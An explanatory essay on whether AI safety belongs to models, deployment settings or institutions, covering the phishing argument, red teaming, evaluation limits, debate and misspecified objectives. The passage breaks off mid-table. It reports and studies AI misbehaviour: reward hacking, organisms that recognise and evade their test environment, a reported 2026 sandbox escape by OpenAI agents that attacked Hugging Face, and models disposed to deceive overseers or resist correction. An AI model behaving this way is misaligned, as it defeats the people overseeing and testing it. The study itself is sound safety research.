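# Where AI safety lies: in models, deployment or institutions, and who takes part in deciding

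## Three answers to the question of what is safe

AI safety is the field of research and practice that seeks to prevent or reduce harm from artificial intelligence. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, found no agreement in practice on which topics belong to the field. They argue that this matters because a discipline's boundaries influence whom the public and politicians treat as experts. Researchers also disagree about what the word "safe" applies to. Some apply it to a trained computer program, some to the setting where people use it, and some to the organisations and rules around both.

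Suppose a man tells a medical chatbot that his arm has felt numb since breakfast. An engineer could test, without involving patients, whether the program behind the chatbot can identify the signs of a stroke and whether it refuses to name a lethal dose of a common drug. But the man uses the program through an app with a hospital's logo and a disclaimer. He may leave out the symptom that matters, or read "you should have this looked at" as permission to wait until Monday, and only someone who watches patients use the app will find that out. A third person could examine the company, which chose the release date and decides who reads the complaints, and the regulator, which may or may not have the power to withdraw the product. All three are investigating whether the chatbot is safe, and they can reach different answers without any of them being mistaken.

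### Terms

A *model* is the trained network itself, apart from any product that a company builds on it. Its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, determine how it turns an input into an output. The network first learns patterns from very large collections of text, images or other data, and further rounds of training then shape its behaviour. *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (Valenzuela and Harding, 2024) describes one common method for these later rounds, reinforcement learning from human feedback. Researchers collect people's preferences between outputs, train a second model to predict those preferences, and use the predictions to adjust the first model.

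An *AI system* is a model together with its instructions, tools, filters and interface. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, makes the same distinction in its glossary, but many authors do not. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) uses "AI system" for something closer to a bare model, perhaps with filters added, that is ready for someone to build into a product. Unclear terms hindered an outside review of Google DeepMind's argument that one of its models was safe enough for use inside the company. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), the reviewers could not tell whether "AI model" meant the language model alone or also its tools, long-term memory and guardrails. They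 also did not learn which teams would use it, or for what.

That second gap concerns the *deployment context*, meaning the users, tasks, workflow and surroundings of an AI system in use. An *institution* is an organisation, or a body of rules and habits, that governs how people build, release, monitor and correct AI. The hospital is part of the chatbot's deployment context when its nurses work alongside the chatbot, and acts as an institution when its board decides whether to buy it.

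Three other terms come up constantly. *Alignment* means making an AI's behaviour, goals and values match the intended ones, though people disagree about whose intentions should count. A *benchmark* is a standardised test, such as a fixed set of medical exam questions, that researchers use to compare models. In *red teaming*, testers pose as malicious users and try to draw out harmful behaviour. For example, they might tell the medical chatbot that they are pharmacists who need to know the lethal dose.

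### The views, strong and moderate

| View | Strong form | Moderate form |
|---|---|---|
| Model view | What a model can do and is disposed to do settles whether it is safe, wherever people use it. | Some hazards are best dealt with in the model, others elsewhere. |
| Deployment view | A safety question has no answer until someone specifies a context of use. | Tests of a model give early signs of harm, but only a study of its use can show whether harm is likely. |
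| Institutional view | Safety belongs to the whole arrangement of people, organisations and incentives, and no technical property can establish it. | Organisations and rules raise or lower the risk, so safety work has to include them. |

The strong model view draws on an argument about advanced AI that Harding and Kirk-Giannini summarise. The argument is that as systems grow more capable, they will increasingly pursue long-range goals without supervision. Those goals may differ from the intended ones, either because training rewarded the wrong thing or because the system learned a goal that fitted its training but diverges from the designers' purpose in other situations. Since resources help with almost any goal, such a system would tend to accumulate them at people's expense. If this is right, the danger lies in the model's weights and doesn't depend much on whether the buyer is a hospital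 or a bank.

People can work on the safety of models and still think that safety work on particular applications is just as necessary. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) uses "upstream" for work on factors that lie beyond any one application, such as a model's ability to evade human control or to explain how to make bombs. "Downstream" safety is the traditional engineering kind, which for a self-driving car includes road layout, speed limits and weather. *AI safety is sometimes a model property* takes a moderate position. It recommends choosing case by case whether to intervene in the model, the system or the deployment context, and rejects blanket rules that exclude any of them.

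*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a study of past technological disasters, gives the plainest statement of the strong institutional view. (AUC is a common measure of how well a program sorts cases into classes.) The paper argues that no technical solution or isolated practice can make AI safe, because safety depends on the entire system of people, organisations, incentives and environments in which AI is designed, developed and deployed. It recommends senior posts for safety staff, rewards for habitual critics, and honest self-examination after near misses, but expects that even with these measures the work of improving safety will never be finished.

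*The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by distinguishing safety from security. It defines security as the enforcement of a boundary set by a policy's owner, and safety as a level of risk from the whole deployed system that society can tolerate. A company that stops its chatbot from discussing lethal doses has therefore achieved some security and may well have reduced real risk, but it has not yet shown that the remaining risk is tolerable.

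The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, makes a milder institutional claim, that risks come from a model's interactions with individuals, organisations and institutions as well as from the model in isolation. The Singapore document adds that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that better methods will not be enough unless developers have stronger reasons to use them.

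In their moderate forms the views are compatible, and some authors hold all three. Weidinger and colleagues divide safety evaluation into layers of capability, human interaction and systemic impact, using misinformation as an example. A capability test can show that a system tends to produce false statements. Whether people believe them depends on who is reading and how clearly the product labels its output, so testing this requires studying people as they use the product. The effect on public knowledge depends on factors such as whether institutions exist to check facts. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, also starts from the premise that capability, interaction and context jointly produce harm. The strong forms of the views, however, conflict over whether anyone can call a model safe or unsafe before knowing who will use it and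 for what.

### How the dispute developed

Much of the technical agenda goes back to Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. The six authors, from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, wrote about accidents, by which they meant cases where a designer had some objective in mind and the resulting system did something harmful and unexpected. They sorted accidents by the point in the design process at which things went wrong, and illustrated five problems with an imaginary office-cleaning robot:

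- **Negative side effects.** The robot knocks over a vase because that is the faster way to clean.
- **Reward hacking.** Rewarded for an office free of messes, it disables its own vision so that it finds none.
- **Scalable oversight.** It must treat a stray sweet wrapper differently from a stray phone, although it can seldom ask the owner.
- **Safe exploration.** While trying out mopping strategies, it puts a wet mop in an electrical outlet.
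- **Distributional shift.** It carries habits learned in an office onto a factory floor, where they are dangerous.

The last of these is already a problem about context. The paper treats it as something better learning methods should equip the robot to handle, rather than as a reason to study factories. It also expresses strong support for work on privacy, fairness, economics and policy, but sets those subjects aside.

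Sociotechnical replies, which treat technology, people and organisations as one system, followed from 2019. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2019) observed that stakeholders interpret safety differently, and called for developers to consider stakeholders' values and needs democratically. Raji and Dobbe's workshop paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024), whose references stop at 2020, examined three of the five problems alongside real cases.

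Raji and Dobbe's example for scalable oversight was a cancer-treatment adviser built on IBM's Watson, in which the M. D. Anderson Cancer Center in Houston invested $62 million over five years. Privacy law prevented the developers from using patient records, so they relied on official guidelines and journal articles. The advice was often too general for the clinic. It was also slow to reflect changes in medicine. When regulators approved a striking new drug on results from 55 patients, four with lung cancer, doctors revised their lung cancer guidelines, but Watson's predictions did not change because four cases were too few to affect them. The programme closed before any physician had trusted the tool with a patient. Raji and Dobbe put more weight on the choice to use machine learning for the task at all than on any defect in the model, which had learned from a poor substitute for clinical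 experience. They wanted affected communities to have a real means of dissent from such choices.

By then two research communities had formed, one around AI safety and the other around AI ethics. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, trace both to the mid-2010s. In their account, the safety community worked first on alignment, often in mathematical terms, while the ethics community gathered around fairness, privacy and accountability as deployed systems began to do visible harm. The two communities clashed openly in 2023. That March the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter drew over 30,000 signatures, as well as sharp criticism from researchers who thought it favoured speculative risks over harms already under way.

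Governments were meanwhile funding AI safety, and Britain announced £100 million for a taskforce on large AI models. That summer, Lazar and Nelson (2023) objected in *AI safety on whose terms?* that the prevailing technical agenda was inadequate. On 1 November, in a speech timed to coincide with a British summit on AI safety, US Vice President Kamala Harris broadened the term to cover threats to individuals, communities and institutions as well as to humanity as a whole. Chen (2023) noted in *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”* that many people applauded the mention of current harms, but that the speech also tied policy to the idea of "safe AI".

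Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave the underlying assumption its name in their March 2024 essay *AI safety is not a model property*, which comes close to the strong deployment view but allows exceptions. The vocabulary has continued to change since then. In 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and shifted its focus to national security and crime. In 2026 the Singapore document, which covers only technical research, devoted a section to society's capacity to withstand failures and misuse, on the grounds that prevention was falling short.

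### A workshop on definitions

On 26 February 2025, the US National Science Foundation held a workshop at the University of Pennsylvania for researchers it had funded to study the safety of learning-based systems, along with other researchers. One working group's task was to define safety. The workshop's report, *Science of Safe AI* (2025), states that no single concise definition exists and sorts the participants' definitions into three types.

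Some definitions of safety concerned the state of a system, ranging from the concrete (a drone does not hit the ceiling) to the very general (bad things do not happen). Others concerned resistance to attack. A third kind concerned the people who deal with a system, who may regard it as unsafe even when it meets the first two kinds of definition. By this third kind, a system should be able to explain itself, and a model that reaches a correct prediction for the wrong reasons counts as unsafe.

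The participants did agree that both safety and the harm from an unsafe action depend on context. A robot that spills water is a nuisance in a laboratory but a hazard in the home of someone who needs assistance. Scale also matters, since a fleet of vehicles sharing one faulty program does more damage than one bad driver. In medicine, according to the report, any new patient may differ from those in the training data, so a clinical system has to check in each case whether its training applies.

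This agreement is notable because the people who reached it were not the technical agenda's usual critics. Most of the grant holders came from control theory, robotics-related engineering and formal methods (the mathematical checking of software), and the organisers had added specialists in machine learning and language processing. The agreement is also limited, since someone could accept everything about the spilled water and still believe that certain models would be dangerous anywhere. The group's proposals stayed largely technical too: formal languages that can express requirements that vary with context, and shared benchmarks covering a variety of safety problems.

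### Who might contribute, and what

AI research has two kinds of "outsiders". A *non-technical expert*, such as a nurse, lawyer or safety inspector, has relevant knowledge from outside machine learning. When a British report on AI safety asked for more technical experts, a writer for the Edinburgh Futures Institute replied that engineers alone cannot design a safe car, because someone has to know what different human bodies can withstand. A *lay participant* takes part as a user, a citizen or someone the technology affects. The same person can be both. A stroke nurse is an expert when she reviews the chatbot's answers for the hospital and a lay participant when she asks it about her own headache.

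Either kind of person might supply *evidence*. The nurse knows which symptoms patients tend to leave out, and a patient can report how he understood the advice. They might also contribute *judgements of tolerable risk*. Weidinger and colleagues point out that evaluators must eventually compare their results with a standard such as "safe enough", and that choosing the standard depends on values. A trial might establish how many strokes the chatbot misses, but not how many misses are acceptable in return for free advice at three in the morning. Finally, they might have *a share in decisions*, meaning some power to alter, delay or stop the product.

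People often supply one of these without having the others. Those who rate outputs for reinforcement learning from human feedback provide thousands of preferences, yet Bo and colleagues observe that researchers treat them as a training signal and not as subjects of study. At a Stanford workshop in November 2023 that brought safety and ethics researchers together, two speakers from Google DeepMind presented a more ambitious arrangement. Focus groups from marginalised communities in the United States discussed how a model should behave, researchers condensed the discussions into rules, and experts, for example in human rights, reviewed the result. Valenzuela and Harding report that audience members questioned how much democratic legitimacy the exercise could confer, because a leading developer had run it and its researchers, not the participants, had written the rules.

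## Can a model be called safe apart from its use?

In their newsletter AI Snake Oil, Narayanan and Kapoor used phishing emails to argue against the assumption that safety is a property of models. These emails trick readers into giving up a password or installing malicious software. In Narayanan and Kapoor's own small tests, a language model used public information to write persuasive phishing emails tailored to a particular person. Such an email might tell the recipient that a project deadline is close and ask her to open an attachment. Colleagues send each other messages like this every day, and nothing in the text is malicious. The harm comes from the attachment, or from the web page behind a link, and the attacker doesn't need to show either to the model.

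### The phishing argument, step by step

The reasoning has four steps:

1. Whether a piece of text does harm often depends on facts outside it, such as where a link leads.
2. The person making the request decides which of those facts reach the model, and an attacker will hold back the incriminating ones.
3. Without them the model can't tell an attacker's request from a marketing department's, so it has to grant both or refuse both.
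4. Refusing both means refusing to write ordinary email, which is too high a price.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences against misuse must lie outside the model. They also draw the much broader conclusion that safety questions are meaningless without a specified context. The email supports the first conclusion far better than the second.

Two more examples follow the same pattern. Someone trying to make a biological weapon would mostly ask about general synthetic biology, such as how to keep cells alive in a laboratory, so the only way to ensure that a model never helped would be for it to refuse all bioengineering questions. A propagandist could use even a model that never stated a falsehood, by asking for accurate summaries of news stories and adding the misleading framing afterwards. The essay cites research on vaccine hesitancy in which true but misleading material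 on social media had 50 times the effect of false material.

The essay's argument is narrower than its title. It is mainly about misuse, both by criminals and by students who get a model to do their homework. It suggests that the same reasoning applies, less strongly, to many cases of bias, accidents and reward hacking, but doesn't work this out. The essay excludes overreliance on flawed legal or medical advice, such as a medical chatbot's failure to recognise a stroke, and accepts that studying models makes sense there.

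They allow exceptions even within misuse. Sexual images of children are harmful whatever anyone does with them, so a model should refuse to make them, and they put the reproduction of memorised copyrighted text in the same category. They originally listed intimate images of people who had not consented as well, but corrected this after a reader pointed out that a model has no information about whether the person consented. They added that refusing to generate any nudity is still a worthwhile tradeoff that many developers make.

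The correction shows how much the argument depends on its fourth step. A model has no more information about consent than about the phishing link, but people can manage without generated nudes, while an assistant that won't write email is useless. Refusal is therefore a poor defence where harmless requests of the same kind are common and valuable, but it can work well where they are rare or dispensable. Deciding which case applies requires looking at each type of misuse separately.

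Narayanan and Kapoor recommend putting defences where attackers use a model's output. For phishing, that means email scanners and lists of blocked web addresses, which work just as well on emails that people write. They also recommend that anyone assessing a release ask about its *marginal risk*, the risk it adds to what existing models and other technologies already make possible. They had earlier judged, with a larger group of colleagues, that openly released models added little risk in the automated search for software vulnerabilities but a substantial amount in the making of non-consensual intimate images.

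They also want a different kind of red teaming. Since someone can always misuse a model, they see little point in testing whether misuse is possible. They want testers to build the strongest attacks that current models allow instead, so that defenders get early warning. They think outsiders should lead this work, because a developer that built a powerful attack it couldn't prevent would have to admit to knowingly releasing the means, which gives it a reason not to look.

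### Models with memory and tools

The second step of the argument assumes that a model has little information beyond the request, which was closer to the truth in March 2024 than it is now. An assistant may read its user's mailbox, search the web and keep notes from earlier conversations. If someone asks an agent with these tools to run a whole phishing campaign, including a fake login page, the agent has evidence of the harmful purpose.

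An attacker can divide the work, requesting the email from one account and the web page from another, or make up an innocent story. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) points out that safety filters that consider context usually infer it from the request, which the attacker writes. The paper proposes checking the user instead, through proof of institutional affiliation or identity checks like those used by banks. A biologist with a confirmed laboratory post could then get an answer that an anonymous user could not. These checks supply the missing context, but they are part of the system around the model rather than something the model learned in training.

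Long records help in a similar way. Narayanan and Kapoor observe in a note that an analyst reviewing an account with hundreds of queries has far more information than a model judging one query at a time, and may also have the finished disinformation campaign as evidence of intent. But that analyst works for whoever hosts the model. Someone who downloads an open model and runs it at home leaves no such record, and chooses what is kept in the model's memory. The premise therefore largely holds against a determined attacker.

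Most users are not attackers and have little reason to hide anything, so memory might help more with them. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) tested part of this idea by asking GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro questions about health and money. People who reported professional experience in healthcare or financial advice wrote profiles of imaginary clients with low, medium and high vulnerability. A highly vulnerable client could have a low income, isolation and a chronic illness. Another AI model scored the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, once for a generic user and once given a client's profile. Answers that scored about 5, or "safe", for the generic user scored about 3, or "somewhat unsafe", for the most vulnerable clients.

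The researchers next added one, three or five facts from the profile to the question so the models could adapt their advice. Scores for the most vulnerable group rose to almost 4, still about a point below the score the same judge gave without seeing the profile. Scores did not differ significantly between the facts that professionals considered most relevant and the facts that users said they would be most likely to mention, and the two lists largely overlapped.

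These numbers are rough, because no human experts checked the judge's scores and the study used single questions instead of conversations. It also left out the memory features that companies now offer. A record built over months could hold far more than five facts and might close more of the gap.

If it did, however, the improvement would not come from the model alone. Two copies of the same weights, one with a year of notes about a patient's kidney disease and one with none, can give advice of very different quality. Tools have a similar effect. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) found that access to search changed what models produced, and it recommends that safety evaluations routinely examine which sources a deployed system uses and whether its safety mechanisms hold. Memory therefore weakens the claim that models lack context, but it strengthens the claim that a model's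 weights don't determine whether its use is safe.

### Changing the model, and certifying it

Cullen O'Keefe replied to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay on 2 May 2024 in *Jural Networks*, his newsletter on AI and law. His reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, takes a case-by-case approach to choosing where to intervene. Narayanan and Kapoor had already accepted intervention in the model in the case of images of child abuse, so the disagreement is narrower than the two titles suggest. It also arises partly because O'Keefe was asking where safety work is worth doing, whereas the essay's broadest claim is about what the word "safe" describes. New tyres make a car journey safer, and a mechanic can fit them without knowing where the driver is going, but it doesn't follow that the safety of the journey is a property of the tyres.

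*Position* (2026), a later paper on limiting what AI can do, describes some of the options for answering O'Keefe's question. It distinguishes control over the training data, changes to the weights and guardrails on the finished system. It considers none of them sufficient alone and recommends using all three. The phishing email suggests why the right mix will vary. A developer could plausibly leave some specialised work on pathogens out of the training data, but not all messages to colleagues about deadlines.

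A reader of the essay who teaches law raised another objection. Terrorists have used planes as weapons and prescription opioids have caused a public health crisis, yet societies still have elaborate rules to ensure that planes and drugs are safe in ordinary use, and perhaps in mildly careless use, apart from what malicious people might do with them. The reader asked why AI models should be different.

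The comparison is evidence against the essay's title but gives less support to the strong model view, because regulators approve a drug for a particular condition and dose, with warnings about who should not take it. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) uses the same two examples to argue for the opposite emphasis. It treats airworthiness certificates and drug approvals as gates that a technology must pass before deployment. It proposes one for AI because it traces institutional failures to things like missing logs, bad incentives and the lack of any way to override a system, none of which is in the model's weights. Still, approval also depends on the product itself, since a compound that is poisonous at every useful dose will be rejected whatever condition it is meant to treat.

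### Why testing before release may not be enough

Both readings of the comparison assume that someone can examine a finished product and then decide whether to release it. Korzekwa (2023) questioned that assumption a year before the essay appeared, in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, written for AI Impacts, a research project on the effects of advanced AI. He discussed policies in which a developer builds a system, evaluates it, and then either releases it or sends it back for more work. He thought such rules might be a useful part of a larger approach, but gave two reasons for thinking they could not be relied on to prevent the major risks from advanced AI.

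One argument is that behaviour during testing is an unreliable guide to behaviour afterwards. Korzekwa's examples are mostly small. In one, a programmer evolved software to sort images and became suspicious when it scored above 90 per cent within about an hour. The images came from two databases, one slower than the other, and the software had learned to sort them by how long each took to arrive. In another, a simulated robot hand trained on human approval learned to hover between the camera and an object so that it only appeared to grasp it.

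Digital organisms are small programs that copy themselves and mutate. The researcher Charles Ofria wanted to stop them evolving to copy themselves faster. He paused the simulation at every mutation, measured the mutant's speed in a separate test environment and removed it if it was faster than its parent. After a while, the organisms in the main simulation began copying themselves faster anyway. They had evolved to recognise the inputs used in the test and stop copying themselves whenever those inputs appeared.

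In Ofria's case, the unwanted tendency was in the organisms, and his test missed it. This supports the model view's claim that a danger can lie in the system itself, but it undermines the usual way of acting on that claim, which is to test a model and announce the result. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) argues more generally that when a test observes only a model's outputs, good results don't limit how high the later risk could be if the conditions that trigger bad behaviour are rare in the test and common in use. This can happen without any deception, for example if a self-driving car is tested mostly on dry roads and then used where it snows all winter.

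Korzekwa's other reason is that an AI can do damage before anyone releases it. A faulty brake line is dangerous only once the car is on the road, but a capable AI still in development might copy itself to other machines, exploit a hardware flaw or talk an employee into helping it. He noted that people fall for simple tricks and that self-spreading software has existed since the 1980s, so an escape might not take great ability. He added that most arguments about catastrophic risk work equally well whether the AI gains influence before or after its release.

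In 2023 this was largely a forecast. By August 2026, according to LawAI (2026), a legal research institute, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Britain's AI Security Institute had all announced, within a few weeks of each other, serious failures to contain AI agents. In July, OpenAI agents escaped from their sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to isolate them from other systems, and broke into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* describes it as the first publicly known case of autonomous agents designing and carrying out such an attack. OpenAI said its models had found and exploited a previously unknown software flaw. The agents had automated a complex attack, a capability that Narayanan and Kapoor had wanted red teaming to give early warning of.

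A rule that applies only when a product goes on sale would come too late for an incident like this. Context still matters, because a sandbox is also a context, with containment of a certain strength, a task for the agents, and people who may or may not be watching. The breach is a reason to count the developer's own premises among the places where an AI is in use.

### Dispositions that travel with the weights

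The phishing argument depends on a person hiding something from the model, so it doesn't cover cases where the harmful aim is the model's own. Several readers of the essay raised this objection, and it is the main reason people worried about advanced AI resist the essay's conclusion. If training has left a model disposed to deceive its overseers or resist correction, every buyer who installs the weights gets that disposition too, and a better email scanner or a clearer disclaimer won't remove it.

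A defender of the deployment view could rightly reply that harm still depends on the setting, since a deceitful model with no tools and a sceptical reader may achieve nothing. But the question about the model is still meaningful. A wine glass is fragile even in a padded box. The box affects whether it breaks, but someone can find out that it is fragile before deciding which shelf to put it on. Similarly, someone can ask whether a model would deceive people if it expected to get away with it. That question mentions circumstances, but no one has to choose a particular clinic or bank before asking it.

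The objection depends on such a disposition staying fixed as the model moves between settings, and there are reasons to doubt that it does. People who have a copy of the weights can retrain them. Even without retraining, Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* warns that harmful aims might spread among AIs while they are in use. Redwood expects the risk to grow as companies give AIs more ways to carry information forward, such as lasting memory, access to more of the company's internal material and learning that continues after release. Of the company reports it examined, only Anthropic's on Claude Mythos explicitly discussed the possibility. If Redwood is right, a developer could inspect the weights perfectly on release day and still miss a problem that begins months later in the notes a system keeps for itself.

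### Rods, motors and robots

Some people who worry about dangerous dispositions don't think of safety as a property of models. David Manheim argues bluntly against that view in *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical research on aligning AI. He says that checking whether something is safe requires a standard it could fail to meet. His example is a metal rod, which engineers rate to bear a certain load for a certain time within a range of temperatures. They can test whether the rod meets the requirements of a given application, and the same rod may pass for one temperature range and fail for another.

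Manheim says language models have nothing comparable. At best, red teaming checks for many known kinds of failure, but it has no standard set in advance and no way to specify where people must not use the system. Until a standard exists, he won't call a model even "partly safe". He considers a publicly released model unsafe unless its developer says what it can safely do, verifies this against a relevant standard and tells people not to use it for anything else.

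One commenter objected to that last step. Two identical cars with identical rods are equally safe, even if a safety standard for rods exists in one case and not in the other. Using an unrated rod would be foolish because the user wouldn't know how strong it is, but the lack of a rating doesn't make the rod weaker. The objection seems right, and it shows that Manheim's wording conflates how much harm a model would do in some use with whether anyone has good grounds for an opinion about it.

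Another commenter went further than Manheim and said that there are no unsafe models, only unsafe applications of them. He made an exception for what he called exotic concerns about models that have learned to pursue goals of their own, which is the case that worries supporters of the model view. He also discussed the tests that an outside group called ARC ran on GPT-4 before its release, to check for certain dangerous abilities. The commenter thought the tests showed that GPT-4 was unlikely to fail in those ways inside *any* system that wasn't already dangerous by itself. He compared this to proof that a car's entertainment system will never take over the steering and drive off a cliff. This example fits his claim poorly, because the finding, though limited, is about the model and holds across a very wide range of uses.

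Safety engineers have more experience with this problem, and many of them think safety emerges from a whole system in operation. McDermid and colleagues call this traditional approach "downstream" safety and give the example of the same humanoid robot in two workplaces. In a care home it may have to touch frail people who move unpredictably, so engineers would limit its force and take special care over its control software. In a factory the people at risk are mostly maintenance staff, and the most important precaution may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they approach.

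Engineering standards do sometimes allow a component to have its own safety analysis. The automotive standard ISO 26262 calls such a component a "safety element out of context". One of the paper's authors advised on such a case, a flat electric motor for cars. A manufacturer might fit one motor to each wheel, or one to the rear axle and one to each front wheel, or use motors only at the back. The analysis had to cover every arrangement, which proved harder than analysing one actual car. The same approach is possible in principle for a language model, but the analysis would have to cover far more uses than the motor's handful of arrangements.

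The paper applies the same thinking to "upstream" safety, the work that AI companies do on general capabilities. Google DeepMind's safety framework, for example, sets a threshold for models that can acquire resources to run more copies of themselves. To a downstream engineer this is not yet a hazard, because the copies might spend their time drawing cats or searching for signs of cancer. Attempts to get round a model's safeguards succeed in tens of per cent of tests, while safety-critical engineering may allow one dangerous failure in a million hours of operation. The paper says that how bad this gap is depends on the context of use, which the companies' frameworks largely leave out.

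McDermid and colleagues still see a use for upstream work. Aircraft engineers give special attention to a few failures with far-reaching effects, such as an engine bursting and cutting through power, hydraulic and fuel lines, and McDermid and colleagues would put the theft of a model's weights in that class. They also suggest using general findings about models to decide what to examine in particular applications. One such finding is distributional shift, the cleaning robot's problem on the factory floor. For a car trained in France and sold in Germany, an engineer would ask whether the two countries' road signs look the same, mean the same thing, and are the same size, so that the car can detect them from the same distance.

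No established method yet connects the two kinds of analysis, and the paper calls for research to develop one. It proposes dividing the regulators' work along similar lines. A maritime authority would assess AI that plans voyages, while a national AI regulator would advise that authority and watch for dangers that cross sectors, such as booking systems failing for every form of transport at once.

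### When one model is safer than another

Buyers and regulators often need to know which of several models is safer. An example with invented figures shows when this question has an answer. Suppose that three models give medical advice both in a clinic, where a nurse reads every answer, and at home, where the patient is alone. The table gives harmful outcomes per 10,000 uses, all equally serious.

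| Model (invented figures) | Clinic | Home |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 40 |
| B | 5 | 20 |
| C | 1 | 10 |

A is safer in the clinic and B is safer at home, so neither is safer apart from where it is used. Averaging the two settings doesn't change this, because the average depends on how much use takes place in each. If half of all uses are in the clinic, A causes 21 harms per 10,000 uses and B causes 12.5. The rates are equal when about 87 per cent of uses are in the clinic, and above that A causes fewer harms. Given the same table, a hospital group and a company that makes phone apps could rightly buy different models.

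C causes fewer harms than A or B in both settings, so it also causes fewer in any mix of the two. Someone who knew only that the model would be used in one of these settings could still call C the safer model. This is a good sense of "safer model", and it resembles the reasoning about a compound that is poisonous at every useful dose. But being safer than A and B doesn't make C safe, since a million uses at home would lead to about 1,000 harmful outcomes, which a society might reasonably find intolerable.

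The claim that C is safer also covers only the settings in which the models were compared. If B turned out to cause fewer harms than C in a school, C would still be safer in clinics and homes, but it could no longer be called safer in general. Claims about misuse have to cover a particularly long list of settings, since attackers pick the one that suits them. A disposition to deceive would matter so much because it might make a model less safe almost everywhere, but that also has to be tested in each setting. "Safer model" has a clear meaning when the ranking holds across the settings that matter.

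Real results contain both patterns. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) ran six models from February 2026 on four safety tests, first by asking them questions directly and then inside various kinds of surrounding software. One kind split each question into parts, had the model answer them separately and combined the answers. Asked directly, DeepSeek V3.2 gave safe answers 70.2 per cent of the time and Llama 4 did so 67.0 per cent. With the splitting software, DeepSeek fell to 55.1 per cent while Llama reached 67.9, which put Llama ahead. Claude Opus 4.6 stayed ahead of both, with 85.2 per cent when asked directly and 69.7 with the splitting software.

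The figures need some care because they pool tests that define "safe" in different ways, and because Gringras had used Opus to help build the testing software. The splitting step also usually removed the multiple-choice options from the parts, so some of the decline may reflect damage to the test more than worse behaviour. Taken at face value, though, the figures show that a ranking can hold while the margin nearly disappears. Opus led Llama by 18 points in one arrangement and by less than two in the other.

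## What each view implies for who should take part

Where safety lies seems a poor guide to who should work on it. If it lies in a model's weights, the work seems to belong to people who can train and inspect models, while if it lies in clinics, companies and regulators, the work seems open to nurses, lawyers and patients. Both inferences are weak because the person who can change a thing may not be the one who can tell what is wrong with it. For example, an optician grinds the lenses, but only the customer can report that the letters on the chart are still blurred.

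### Experiments on the judges

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) starts from an aim that belongs to the model view, which is to train advanced AI to reliably do what people want. Since nobody can write down rules that capture human values, the AI would have to learn them from people's answers to many questions, much as in reinforcement learning from human feedback. If people always answered accurately, the remaining problems would all be about machine learning. But people have limited knowledge and biases, and their answers depend on how a question is asked. The AI would then learn the errors in their answers.

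Irving and Askell's main example is a training method called debate. Two AIs argue for different answers to a question, and a person decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. They hope that honest debaters will win, because an honest debater can point out errors that the judge would never have found alone. But if judges reward debaters for confirming their prejudices, training will produce an AI that is good at exploiting prejudice. Irving and Askell guessed that debate works only with judges above some threshold of ability, but they didn't know whether people are above it. AI could not yet debate in ordinary language, so they proposed finding out with people as both debaters and judges. Models can now do the debating, but we still don't know whether people are good enough judges.

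Irving and Askell had tried this informally. In one debate between two experts in theoretical computer science, a layperson who was there throughout mistook the liar for the honest expert. The layperson had misunderstood the question, and the honest expert didn't realise this, so never cleared it up. For the next debate, the organisers let the lay judge ask questions during it. This time every judge identified the honest expert, including several people who only read the transcript. Two debates prove very little, and Irving and Askell offer the second only as an illustration. But a better grasp of computer science would not have helped the experts prevent the first failure.

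Irving and Askell concluded that a background in machine learning was not enough to run such experiments, and called for psychologists, economists, political scientists and others. They also announced that OpenAI, where they worked, was hiring full-time social scientists for this work. So even a programme aimed entirely at the model can need non-technical experts.

However, the invitation is narrower than the title suggests, because it is addressed to people who know how to design rigorous experiments on human judgement. That leaves out most nurses and lawyers and many social scientists. Lay participants would be far more numerous, perhaps tens of thousands in millions of short interactions, but their role would be limited to answering questions and judging debates. The organisers could train or drop those who judged badly. Participants would provide evidence about what they value but would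 have no power under this scheme to stop the product.

### What an objective leaves out

Asking people questions reveals only what someone thought to ask about. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves what can happen to the things left out. In its mathematical model, a person cares about *L* attributes of the world and is better off whenever any of them rises. Each attribute has a minimum, and because resources are limited, raising one past a certain point means lowering another. The person gives a robot, which stands for any AI, an objective that mentions only *J* of them, where *J* is less than *L*. The robot then keeps changing the world to score higher on that objective.

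Suppose the robot has reached a final state in which an attribute missing from the objective is still above its minimum. The robot could score higher by lowering that attribute a little and using the freed resources to raise one that is in the objective, so the state wasn't final. In any final state, every omitted attribute must therefore be at its minimum, even though nobody wanted it there.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a content recommendation system whose designers care about four things: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The true value of a state is the sum of the four, and because attention is limited, their squares can add up to at most 100. The designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the system's objective. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are costly to measure, and well-being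 is extremely hard to measure. The table shows one possible path, using invented starting values and assuming that no attribute can fall below zero.

| Stage | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Score on the objective | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
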